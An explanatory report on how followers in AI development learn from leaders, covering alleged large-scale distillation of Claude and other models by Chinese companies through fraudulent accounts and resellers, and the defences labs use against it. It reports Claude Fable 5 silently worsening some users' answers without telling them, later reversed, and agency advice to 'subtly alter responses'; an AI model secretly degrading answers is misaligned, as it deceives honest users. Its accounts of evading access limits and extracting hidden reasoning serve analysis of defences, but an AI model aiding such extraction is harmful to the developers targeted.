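A leader that stops to improve safety may lose its lead. The counterargument is that followers depend on the leader for much of their progress, so they slow down when it does.

In the same example, with the leader back at its original speed, both sides are right, but over different periods. If the leader stops for six weeks, the follower still has plenty to copy, so it keeps 94 per cent of its usual pace and the gap falls from 8 points to 6.9. If the leader stops for a year, the follower moves at only 63 per cent of its usual pace and closes most of the gap. When the leader resumes after a six-week pause, the gap gradually returns to 8 points, so the follower also ends up about six weeks behind where it would have been, with most of that delay coming after the pause.

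This assumes there is only one leader to copy. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on the ECI, and Google was three points behind. If one of them stops advancing, the others don't have to wait for it, and a follower can learn from them instead.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) and found that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is about a twentieth of the delay, which is plausible when only one of several companies pauses and most of its own research continues. The delay is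 too recent to check this forecast against what followers do.

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The faster progress is, the more a lab gives up by waiting. At a tenfold gain a year, 14 days of progress amounts to an improvement of about 9 per cent, and at a hundred-thousandfold gain a year it amounts to a factor of 1.6.

Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Unlike a delay in training, this lets Anthropic keep using the new models while followers cannot learn from them. The published lag could then shrink even as the true lag grows, because analysts would be comparing new open-weight models with Anthropic's old ones.

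## Reported distillation of American models by Chinese companies

If leaders stopped selling their best models, how much followers lost would depend partly on how much they train on those models' answers. American developers have accused Chinese companies of this practice, called distillation, since early 2025. In 2026 Anthropic began to publish counts, and three American government agencies called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' AI development. There is good evidence that Chinese companies collected answers on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about how much this improved their models.

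### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so Chinese developers reach them through resellers and false accounts. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) said that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of one request and Claude's reply. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Most of the traffic concerned programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

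OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access limits and harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, Lawfare reports.

In a letter to two American senators on 10 June, Anthropic said that people linked to Qwen, Alibaba's AI laboratory, had used almost 25,000 accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic described this as the largest known attack of its kind on the company.

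The September disclosure was far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
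| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 20,000 |

These figures add up to about 190 million exchanges. Adding the June figure would count some exchanges twice, because the two periods for Alibaba overlap. At least 122 million of Alibaba's 151 million were not in the June letter, so either Alibaba collected them after 5 June or Anthropic had not yet traced them to the company. The totals are also a poor way to rank the companies, because Anthropic counted DeepSeek's exchanges over two weeks and Moonshot's over three months. DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's.

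Many of these exchanges served purposes other than supplying new examples for a student model to copy. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its RL environments and to study model design. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the answers for training. Anyone who tested these models through the companies' own services at the time may have measured Claude by mistake, though tests on downloaded weights avoid this problem.

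The counts also miss some distillation. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and Anthropic could not have identified those conversations as traffic from SenseTime. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect customers' exchanges with the models, which is plausible but unproven.

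### How far to trust the counts

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which has not published the underlying logs. It says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and the machines involved, and that other firms sometimes saw the same activity. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans.

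These details make the identifications believable, but the totals are harder to trust because Anthropic had to decide which exchanges belonged to which company and does not explain how it did so. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Even SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American policy organisation that wants stronger protection against distillation, describes the February and June counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

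Anthropic also has an interest in making these accusations. It competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for restricting chip exports to China. OpenAI and Google compete with those companies too, but their separate complaints make it unlikely that Anthropic mistook ordinary traffic for distillation.

### The American government's advisory

In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused organisations based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the practice let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

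The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI went further in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government probably knew. They called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development.

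The advisory bases this on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. A company can collect an enormous number of answers and still make most of its progress by other means. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, had their own large research programmes, although some of their research spending may have gone on preparing distilled data.

The part about DeepSeek also has a problem with dates. The advisory says that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Most of the twelve did not exist yet:

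| Model on the advisory's list | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| "GPT-4 Mini" (probably GPT-4o mini) | July 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | March to April 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano" (probably GPT-4.1 nano) | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
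| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

Nine of the twelve came out after R1, and three of those nine came out after mid-2025. The agencies most likely meant DeepSeek's later models too. DeepSeek updated V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, and released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. It could have trained V3.2 on output from all twelve. If the agencies did mean the later models, the list may be right, but the campaign must have lasted longer than the advisory says. The agencies may also have merged records of several campaigns without checking the dates.

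We learn little from either explanation about the original R1, the most important model in the history of AI imitation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* recalls that when R1 came out, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning traces. Yet the advisory lists GPT-4o and not o1, the reasoning model that R1 matched. DeepSeek could have trained on GPT-4o's answers, but GPT-4o did not produce long reasoning traces like o1's. There is therefore still little public evidence that R1 depended on distilling o1.

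The advisory's account of Moonshot raises similar doubts. Its list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use, so the agencies seem to have mixed ordinary use with covert extraction. They also say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected Kimi K3.

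Anthropic's September report does not settle the question. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the more capable Mythos models, apparently Z.ai's abandoned attempt to distill Fable. Its description of Moonshot's campaign mentions Opus, an older line of Claude models. Anthropic says it has published only a selection of cases, so the agencies may know of something it left out.

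### The replies

Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to changes in its architecture. That can be true even if Moonshot also distilled Claude, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

Chinese officials describe distillation as a standard technique. The state newspaper Global Times made the same argument in June. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime appeared in Anthropic's September report. That month, China threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

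Distillation is a standard technique, as Anthropic and the American agencies both acknowledge. In November 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found distillation in ordinary industrial use, so the word does not always refer to something covert. But Anthropic's complaint is about false accounts and a competitor's use of its outputs, and routine distillation elsewhere in Chinese industry is weak evidence of how Alibaba trained Qwen.

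After the February disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that critics in the United States and elsewhere saw a double standard, because American developers had trained their own models on books and web pages without asking the authors. Other critics see the accusations as lobbying. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's June letter asked the government to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese laboratories, and a company that wants its competitors punished has a reason to describe them as dangerous. Both criticisms may be fair, but neither is evidence that the exchanges did not take place.

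There is much less public evidence of American companies distilling one another's models. Lambert says distillation is not confined to China. Academics and developers of open models in the United States worried for years about breaking API terms that forbid training competing models on the outputs, but by early 2026 no company had acted against any of the smaller developers. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, points out that a Western laboratory could lawfully learn from the Chinese company Moonshot's open Kimi model when it built its own model, Inkling, but could not have used outputs from GPT or Claude in the same way. American companies may distil American models less than Chinese companies do, or they may have less reason to publicise it when they catch each other.

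### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert assumed that each exchange in the February disclosure contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models contained about 4.3 billion. Using Lambert's lower figure for every company gives:

| Company and disclosure | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Multiple of the R1 examples |
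|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.3 |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8 |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 130 billion | 30 |
| Xiaomi, September | 0.4 million | 4 billion | 0.9 |
| Z.ai, September | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8 |
| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 121 billion | 28 |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 230 billion | 53 |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 350 |

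These figures probably overstate how much new text the companies obtained. An agent usually sends the whole history of its task with every request, so the same text passes through the model many times. If an agent makes 40 requests and each adds 500 tokens to the history, the average exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, but only 500 of them are new. On that assumption, Alibaba obtained about 75 billion tokens of new text, a twentieth of the figure in the table but still about 18 times as many tokens as in the R1 examples.

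The agencies' "billions of tokens" is much less than the table implies for Alibaba alone. They may have been speaking loosely or using earlier data, or the exchanges may have been much shorter than Lambert assumed.

Collecting answers costs little compared with the rest of a developer's research. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, MiniMax's 130 billion tokens would cost $1.3 million, less than 1 per cent of the $141 million it spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. Alibaba's 1.5 trillion tokens would cost $15 million. The actual costs were probably lower, because some resellers use stolen credentials and the companies share subscriptions bought in bulk.

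The advisory calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. Buying that data would hardly have changed the figure, since buying as many tokens as the R1 examples contained would cost $43,000 at the same price.

Because the answers are so cheap, a company's willingness to collect them is weak evidence of how valuable they are. MiniMax's quick switch to Anthropic's newest model shows that it expected some benefit, but even a small improvement would have been worth the expense.

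### Whether the companies that took most gained most

The companies with the highest counts do not have the best models. MiniMax's count was nearly four times Moonshot's in February, and Alibaba's was more than six times Moonshot's in September, but Moonshot released the model that Raschka ranked as the best open-weight one in December. Z.ai, with a count about a fortieth of Alibaba's, made GLM-5.3, whose cyberattack skills alarmed two congressional committees.

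This comparison is too crude to show that distillation doesn't help. The counts cover only Claude, for periods of two weeks to three months. Companies that are further behind also have more reason to distil, which could hide a real benefit. And Alibaba is far larger than Moonshot, with more models to train and more teams that might want Claude's help.

How the gap changed over time does not show a clear effect of distillation either. By SCSP's approximate readings of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the catching up therefore happened before or around the start of the campaigns in the advisory, and the gap grew during their first year. American developers were also improving quickly in 2025, so the gap might have grown more without distillation.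 SCSP warns that benchmark scores cannot separate Chinese companies' own progress from what they gained by distilling.

Lambert doubts that the February campaigns were crucial to the Chinese companies' post-training, and thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next large model. The way DeepSeek used the exchanges supports his view, since some were for grading answers and others were for writing replies on politically sensitive subjects that would satisfy Chinese censors. The number of exchanges alone doesn't support it, because at 10,000 tokens each they would contain a third as many tokens as the R1 examples, which greatly improved a model with 32 billion parameters.

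The largest counts are just as hard to interpret. According to Lambert, developers' fine-tuning datasets contain on the order of a million prompts. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 150 times as many, so it must have discarded most of them, used them in an earlier stage of training that takes more text, or wanted them for something else. Anthropic says it found in unpublished research that distillation can substantially improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. If so, the extra exchanges may have added little.

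Volume can therefore be evidence that a company made a serious effort, but almost any of these counts could have led to either a large gain or a small one. What the company asked for probably matters more. Lambert thinks a leader's answers help most when a follower enters a field where it has no good examples of its own, such as research-level physics. The follower still has to generate and filter more data and do a lot of RL. He expects distillation to matter less as RL accounts for more of a model's final performance.

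A direct measurement would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1's answers. The accused companies could do this but have little reason to publish the result.

The value of the answers also depends on what a follower could use instead. Interconnected, a newsletter about technology and China (unrelated to Interconnects), argued in June that Chinese start-ups distil mainly because they lack good data. China has few equivalents of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write training examples, while large companies such as Alibaba can use data from their other businesses. Alibaba's enormous count, which became public soon afterwards, fits badly with the claim about large companies, but the claim about start-ups is more convincing. Answers from Claude are worth at most what it would cost to get equally useful examples elsewhere,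 and Interconnected argued that a Chinese data industry would be fairly easy to build. It therefore expects an end to distillation to set some companies back only temporarily.

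## Technical and commercial defences against distillation

An answer that helps a customer usually helps a student model too. A mathematician who asks for a proof wants every step, and so does a follower collecting training examples. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues point out that leaving out steps makes the answer worse for both. In TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, Erik Cambria, a professor of artificial intelligence in Singapore, calls the boundary between legitimate use and exploitation "often blurry".

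A leader therefore has to find differences between followers and customers. Customers can often do without the model's reasoning, they send far fewer requests, and they read the answers instead of training on them. Most defences leaders have tried rely on one of these differences. If no defence is enough, a leader can refuse to sell the model at all.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI has shown customers only summaries of its models' reasoning since o1, and Anthropic and Google now do the same. Customers still get the full answer, but followers lose the text that would be most useful for training a student model. Summaries are also less likely than full reasoning traces to reveal a password the model has seen. However, customers can no longer check exactly how the model reached its answer, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes being able to do so as one reason people trust the model.

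Agents also reveal some of their reasoning in the remarks they write between actions. Anthropic has a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replace remarks of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own risk assessment. As of mid-2026, Anthropic did this only for Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic tested these defences by training base models on transcripts from real use. It counts a distillation attack as successful if the follower obtains roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and its model improves at programming, cyberattacks or biology. The defences clearly reduced the improvement in programming and cyberattacks, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against someone who tries to get around them.

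Javaheri and colleagues object that such tests stop too early, because a real follower would then train its student with RL. They compared a student that had learned from a teacher's full reasoning with one that had learned only from what a summary reveals. The second student was worse right after distillation, but once both had gone through RL, they scored essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests. The researchers got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

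Distillation only has to give a student model its first, rare successes, because RL can then make them reliable. Javaheri and colleagues think a rough idea of the teacher's approach is enough to produce those first successes, so hiding the details does little to help the leader.

The students in these experiments had at most 3 billion parameters, and all the tests were in mathematics. The companies that Anthropic accuses of distillation train models hundreds of times larger and mainly wanted help with programming and tools. The experiments show that Anthropic's own result, which it measured before any RL, could overstate the protection from summaries, but they do not prove that summaries fail against those companies.

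### Preserved thinking

Followers have also tried to get the hidden reasoning itself. OpenAI has said that users linked to Moonshot tried this with its models. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a rule against one common approach, which its *Preserved thinking* describes.

Software that uses Claude through the API sends the whole conversation back with each new request. This includes "thinking blocks", encrypted records of Claude's earlier reasoning that the developer can return but not read. The API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages as when Claude produced it. If any of these have changed, the API rejects the request, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option.

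Honest developers may want to change earlier parts of a conversation to shorten it, insert a reminder or give Claude a new tool halfway through. They have to either adapt their software or lose the thinking blocks, and losing them can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. To limit the disruption, Anthropic first applied the rule to accounts created on or after 31 August, because it finds most distillation among new accounts. For its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to everyone.

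On several recent Anthropic models, only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can reuse it. This protects private information in leaked transcripts. It also makes it harder for a follower to continue its collected conversations from a new account after a ban.

Anthropic does not say how much distillation the rule has stopped. If the finding about summaries also holds for large models, full traces help a follower little more than the summaries every customer can see, so the rule protects less than it seems to.

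### Detecting suspicious accounts

A leader can seldom detect distillation from a single request. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Any business might send that, but few would send tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers, programs that sort traffic into categories, to look for repetition, a narrow focus on skills that are valuable in training, and accounts that act together. It has also tightened identity checks in its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers had often used them to open false accounts.

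In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended watching for customers whose use is out of proportion to their subscription. CyberInsider lists other signs from the advisory, including new accounts that reach their limits immediately and automated activity around the clock.

Even an accurate detector can flag many honest customers if distillers are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the others. It flags 95 distillers and 999 honest customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts are innocent. The leader can wrongly flag fewer customers by using a stricter detector, but will then miss more distillers. A detector that catches half of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in 10,000 would flag 50 distillers and about 10 honest customers.

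Looking at many requests together reduces this problem but requires the leader to keep records. Anthropic is moving towards storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, according to ai.rud.is. The stated purpose is to recognise cyberattacks and weapons projects that look harmless one request at a time, but the records would also help against distillation. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to store none of their data lose that privacy.

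Detection also tends to come late. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training, which gave Anthropic a rare view of a whole campaign. Even so, the campaign ran to millions of exchanges. Javaheri and colleagues think current systems for analysing groups of requests mostly find campaigns after the fact. They consider real-time detection the most promising research direction because it does not require making answers worse.

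Bans also have a limited effect, because the reseller networks replace the accounts they lose. The follower still loses time and money with each ban, but Anthropic's counts were much higher in September than in February, with no sign that bans had stopped the largest campaigns by the summer.

### Sharing information between companies

A follower that divides its requests among several providers may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies' advisory recommends going further by comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and services that resell access to several models.

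In its April memo, the White House promised to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help the companies coordinate, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. Lawfare welcomed the speed of the response but was "underwhelmed" by the promised actions.

Sharing information has helped Anthropic identify some of the companies, but no public data show how many campaigns it has prevented. Sharing is also less effective if some good providers don't take part, because a follower needs only one that does not recognise it.

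### Answers that mislead a student

Some researchers have tried to make models produce answers that people can use but that a student model learns poorly from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, which changes how the teacher model picks each word.

The leader does not know which student the follower will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. It first calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would do the most harm to its results on some task, such as mathematics. It then saves a second copy of the proxy with that change. If the damaged copy is more likely than the original to write a particular word, training on that word should push a student in the harmful direction. The score for each word is

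Δ = (ln p_damaged − ln p_proxy) / ε

where ε is the size of the change to the weights. The teacher then picks each word with a probability proportional to

p^(1/τ) × exp(λΔ)

where p is the teacher's ordinary probability, τ is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Taking the earlier example of a text that begins "She poured a cup of", with invented scores and a temperature of 1:

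| | tea | coffee | soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's ordinary probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Score Δ | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability with λ = 1 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Probability with λ = 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.82 |

At the lower strength, the teacher model is still most likely to write its top-ranked word, but at the higher strength it writes its lowest-ranked word four times in five.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling with a teacher of 7 billion parameters and a student of 3 billion. The student came from a different model family than the proxy, so the defence did not depend on guessing the student's design. Simply making the teacher's choices more random could also leave the student worse than before distillation, but only by reducing the teacher's accuracy to 20 per cent. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student with the teacher still at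 70 per cent.

This is a much better trade-off, but few customers would accept it. In one published example from a teacher at about 71 per cent accuracy, the reasoning begins with the word "fiber" repeated, followed by a statement that the model was not designed for sales calculations, and then a correct solution to the problem. At 28 per cent accuracy, most of the reasoning is gibberish in a mixture of languages.

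### Tests of altered answers

Whether such a defence works depends on what the follower is assumed to do. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a follower by how many requests it can make, how many different questions it has, and what the API allows it to send and see. The paper reports that when antidistillation sampling was set so that the teacher lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy, the student in the original test lost about 40 per cent. A follower that took ordinary care with its data got a markedly better student than the original test had suggested, without making extra requests.

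Javaheri and colleagues then checked whether the damage would survive RL. They trained students on answers from teachers that the defence had made 10, 30 and 86 per cent less accurate. After RL, the students of the first two teachers were almost as good as a student trained on unaltered answers. They were also better than a student trained only with RL, so the altered answers still helped. The damage lasted only in the student of the third teacher, whose answers were too inaccurate for anyone to want to buy.

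Newer methods try to do less harm to the customer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the reasoning after the teacher finishes, so the final answers stay the same, and reports success against students with up to 32 billion parameters. *Hiding in Plain Sight* alters only the few sentences that most influence the rest of the reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to keep the defended teacher's reasoning fluent. It notes that antidistillation sampling needs extra computation for every word and sometimes makes the teacher switch languages partway through an English problem.

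Most of these methods have passed only easy tests. *DistillGuard* (2026), a framework for comparing defences, assumes a naive follower that trains on whatever it receives. Testing against such a follower can reveal that a defence fails, since a cleverer follower would do at least as well, but it can't show that a defence works. Libon and colleagues warn that companies and governments may rely on defences that work only against a naive follower, and so neglect better ones.

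Anthropic has already used one form of alteration in a product. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for its programming agent, Claude Code, showed that the company silently adds descriptions of invented tools to some requests. These are presumably meant to contaminate the data of anyone who records the sessions for training.

### Fable 5's silent safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and made some of Claude Fable 5's answers worse without telling the people who received them. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the system card, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards, and Willison (2026) preserved the original wording. For requests about developing leading language models, such as building a pretraining system or designing AI chips, Anthropic would change the prompt or adjust the model to limit its help. It expected this to affect about 0.03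 per cent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

The secret measure targeted possible competitors but was not aimed at distillation. Fable 5 had a separate safeguard for suspected distillation, which, according to the system card, would be visible to the user.

Willison objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research its maker dislikes, and many researchers were angry. Anthropic reversed the policy on 11 June, two days after publishing the system card. "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize," it said in a statement that Willison reproduces. Requests that triggered the safeguard would instead go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users would see the switch.

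In the statement, Anthropic said it had chosen secrecy because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model quickly with very few false alarms. In the revised *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner, so some honest users now have their requests sent to the older model by mistake. But they know when this happens and can rephrase the request or use another company's model.

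*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, also calls the secrecy a serious mistake, but accepts that Anthropic is entitled to refuse to help others build leading models, whether for safety or competitive reasons.

Three months later the three American agencies recommended something similar, advising companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. According to CyberInsider, this applies only to activity that the provider has identified with high confidence. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that the agencies want companies to tell legitimate researchers about the practice, but not the suspects, and that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake gets worse answers and has no way to find out.

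Secretly giving followers worse answers, as the agencies suggest, could delay them for longer than a ban. A banned follower knows at once that it has lost access and can start again elsewhere, but one that receives subtly worse answers may waste weeks training on them. However, according to the same advisory, Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Most honest customers do not, so those flagged by mistake could take longer than the followers to notice the worse answers.

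### Marking the output

A leader can also watermark its answers so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. Typically, a secret key divides the possible next words into two groups at each point in the text, and the model slightly favours one group. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can detect the watermark by counting the favoured words.

A student picks up some of this preference. Without training on marked text, about half of its words would come from the favoured group. Suppose that training on marked answers raises this to 52 per cent. A 10,000-word sample would then contain 5,200 favoured words instead of 5,000. Chance alone would produce an excess this large only about once in 30,000 tries, and a longer text would provide much stronger evidence.

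Sander and colleagues called this effect "radioactivity" in 2024. According to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), they reported results that would occur by chance less than once in 10^30 tries, even when the teacher was a closed model and the test used different questions from the training. At the rates in the example, a result this strong would take about 80,000 words.

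Detection can be much harder in practice. *Watermark Basins* (2026) trained 1,200 students on marked reasoning and tried to identify them from their outputs alone, accepting one false accusation for every thousand innocent models. The results depended on whether the key used one preceding token or three to divide the next ones:

| | Key uses 1 token | Key uses 3 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues' detector | 29% of students found | 1.3% |
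| *Watermark Basins* | 79% | 45% |

The newer detector first removes the changes that any student would show after training on mathematics, then checks whether what remains fits the real key better than decoy keys that the teacher never used. It is a large improvement, but with the harder kind of mark it still misses more than half of the students.

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students could also lose a mark in later training, and that the least noticeable marks took many more examples to learn. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) proposes a mark designed specifically to recognise students. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) extends the idea to students that never see the teacher's text and learn only from the teacher's grades. In its tests, the mark was still detectable after further training. The method could matter for DeepSeek, which used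 Claude partly to grade answers.

Marking affects honest users very little, and it does not hinder the follower unless somebody acts on the result. *TextSeal* (2026) found that student models trained on marked reasoning gained 10 to 15 percentage points on a mathematics test, about as much as those trained on unmarked reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) explicitly requires its marks to leave the student's accuracy almost unchanged.

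Anthropic can tell from its logs that a company collected its models' answers, but not that the company trained on them. A strong mark in the company's finished model would show that it did, though not how much the training improved the model. The company could still have picked up the marked text by accident, as DeepSeek said it did with web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models. The leader would need to show that the mark was too strong for accidental copying to explain.

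Claude's newer models mark their text to help people recognise it as written by AI. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says that models launched in the European Union since 2 August 2026 do this from the first day, under a European code of practice on AI-generated content. Anthropic has not said whether it can find the same mark in a student model trained on that text.

### Withholding the strongest models

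Not selling the model is more reliable than any of these defences. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners, mainly organisations that defend important software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company disclosed a more capable system, which it calls Model 2. Anthropic has no plans to release it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

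When a leader restricts access to a model, followers without access can't train on its answers. They still learn from the announcement that such a model is possible, and they can keep learning from whatever the leader does sell. Restricted access can also fail. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that, for about two weeks, could reach several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed the gap within 90 minutes of learning about it.

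A leader that delays releasing a model gives up sales and experience with customers, and how much it loses depends on its rivals. Suppose a model could earn $100 million a month until a newer one replaces it a year after it is finished. Once the model is on sale, a follower can distil it and launch a competitor six months later, halving the leader's monthly income. If the leader sells the model immediately, it earns $900 million. If it waits three months, it earns $750 million, because it loses three months of sales but the follower also arrives three months later. If another company sells an equally good model from the start, the follower can distil that one and arrive on the original date, so a leader that waits earns only $600 million. The example ignores sales that the leader would lose to the other company directly.

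These losses may be worth accepting if the leader gains enough by using the model for its own research in the meantime. Because of them, a company would rarely withhold a model just to prevent copying, though it might do so for safety reasons.

As a compromise, a developer can withhold only some abilities. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but classifiers block most of its help with cyberattacks and advanced biology. In tests of cyber skills, it performs about as well as the older Opus 4.8. A follower can still learn programming from Fable 5, but not the skills Anthropic considers most dangerous. Javaheri and colleagues say that these blocks reportedly defeated an attempt to distil Fable 5's cyber skills, presumably the one that Z.ai abandoned. They consider such restrictions reasonable because relatively few customers need the blocked answers. Security researchers do need them, and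 must use a weaker model unless Anthropic approves their access to Mythos 5.

### First signs of an effect

On 26 November 2026 Reuters published the first evidence that these defences had slowed a developer. Two people familiar with the matter said Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One of them said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which carried the report, presents the delay as proof that OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed Chinese AI development.

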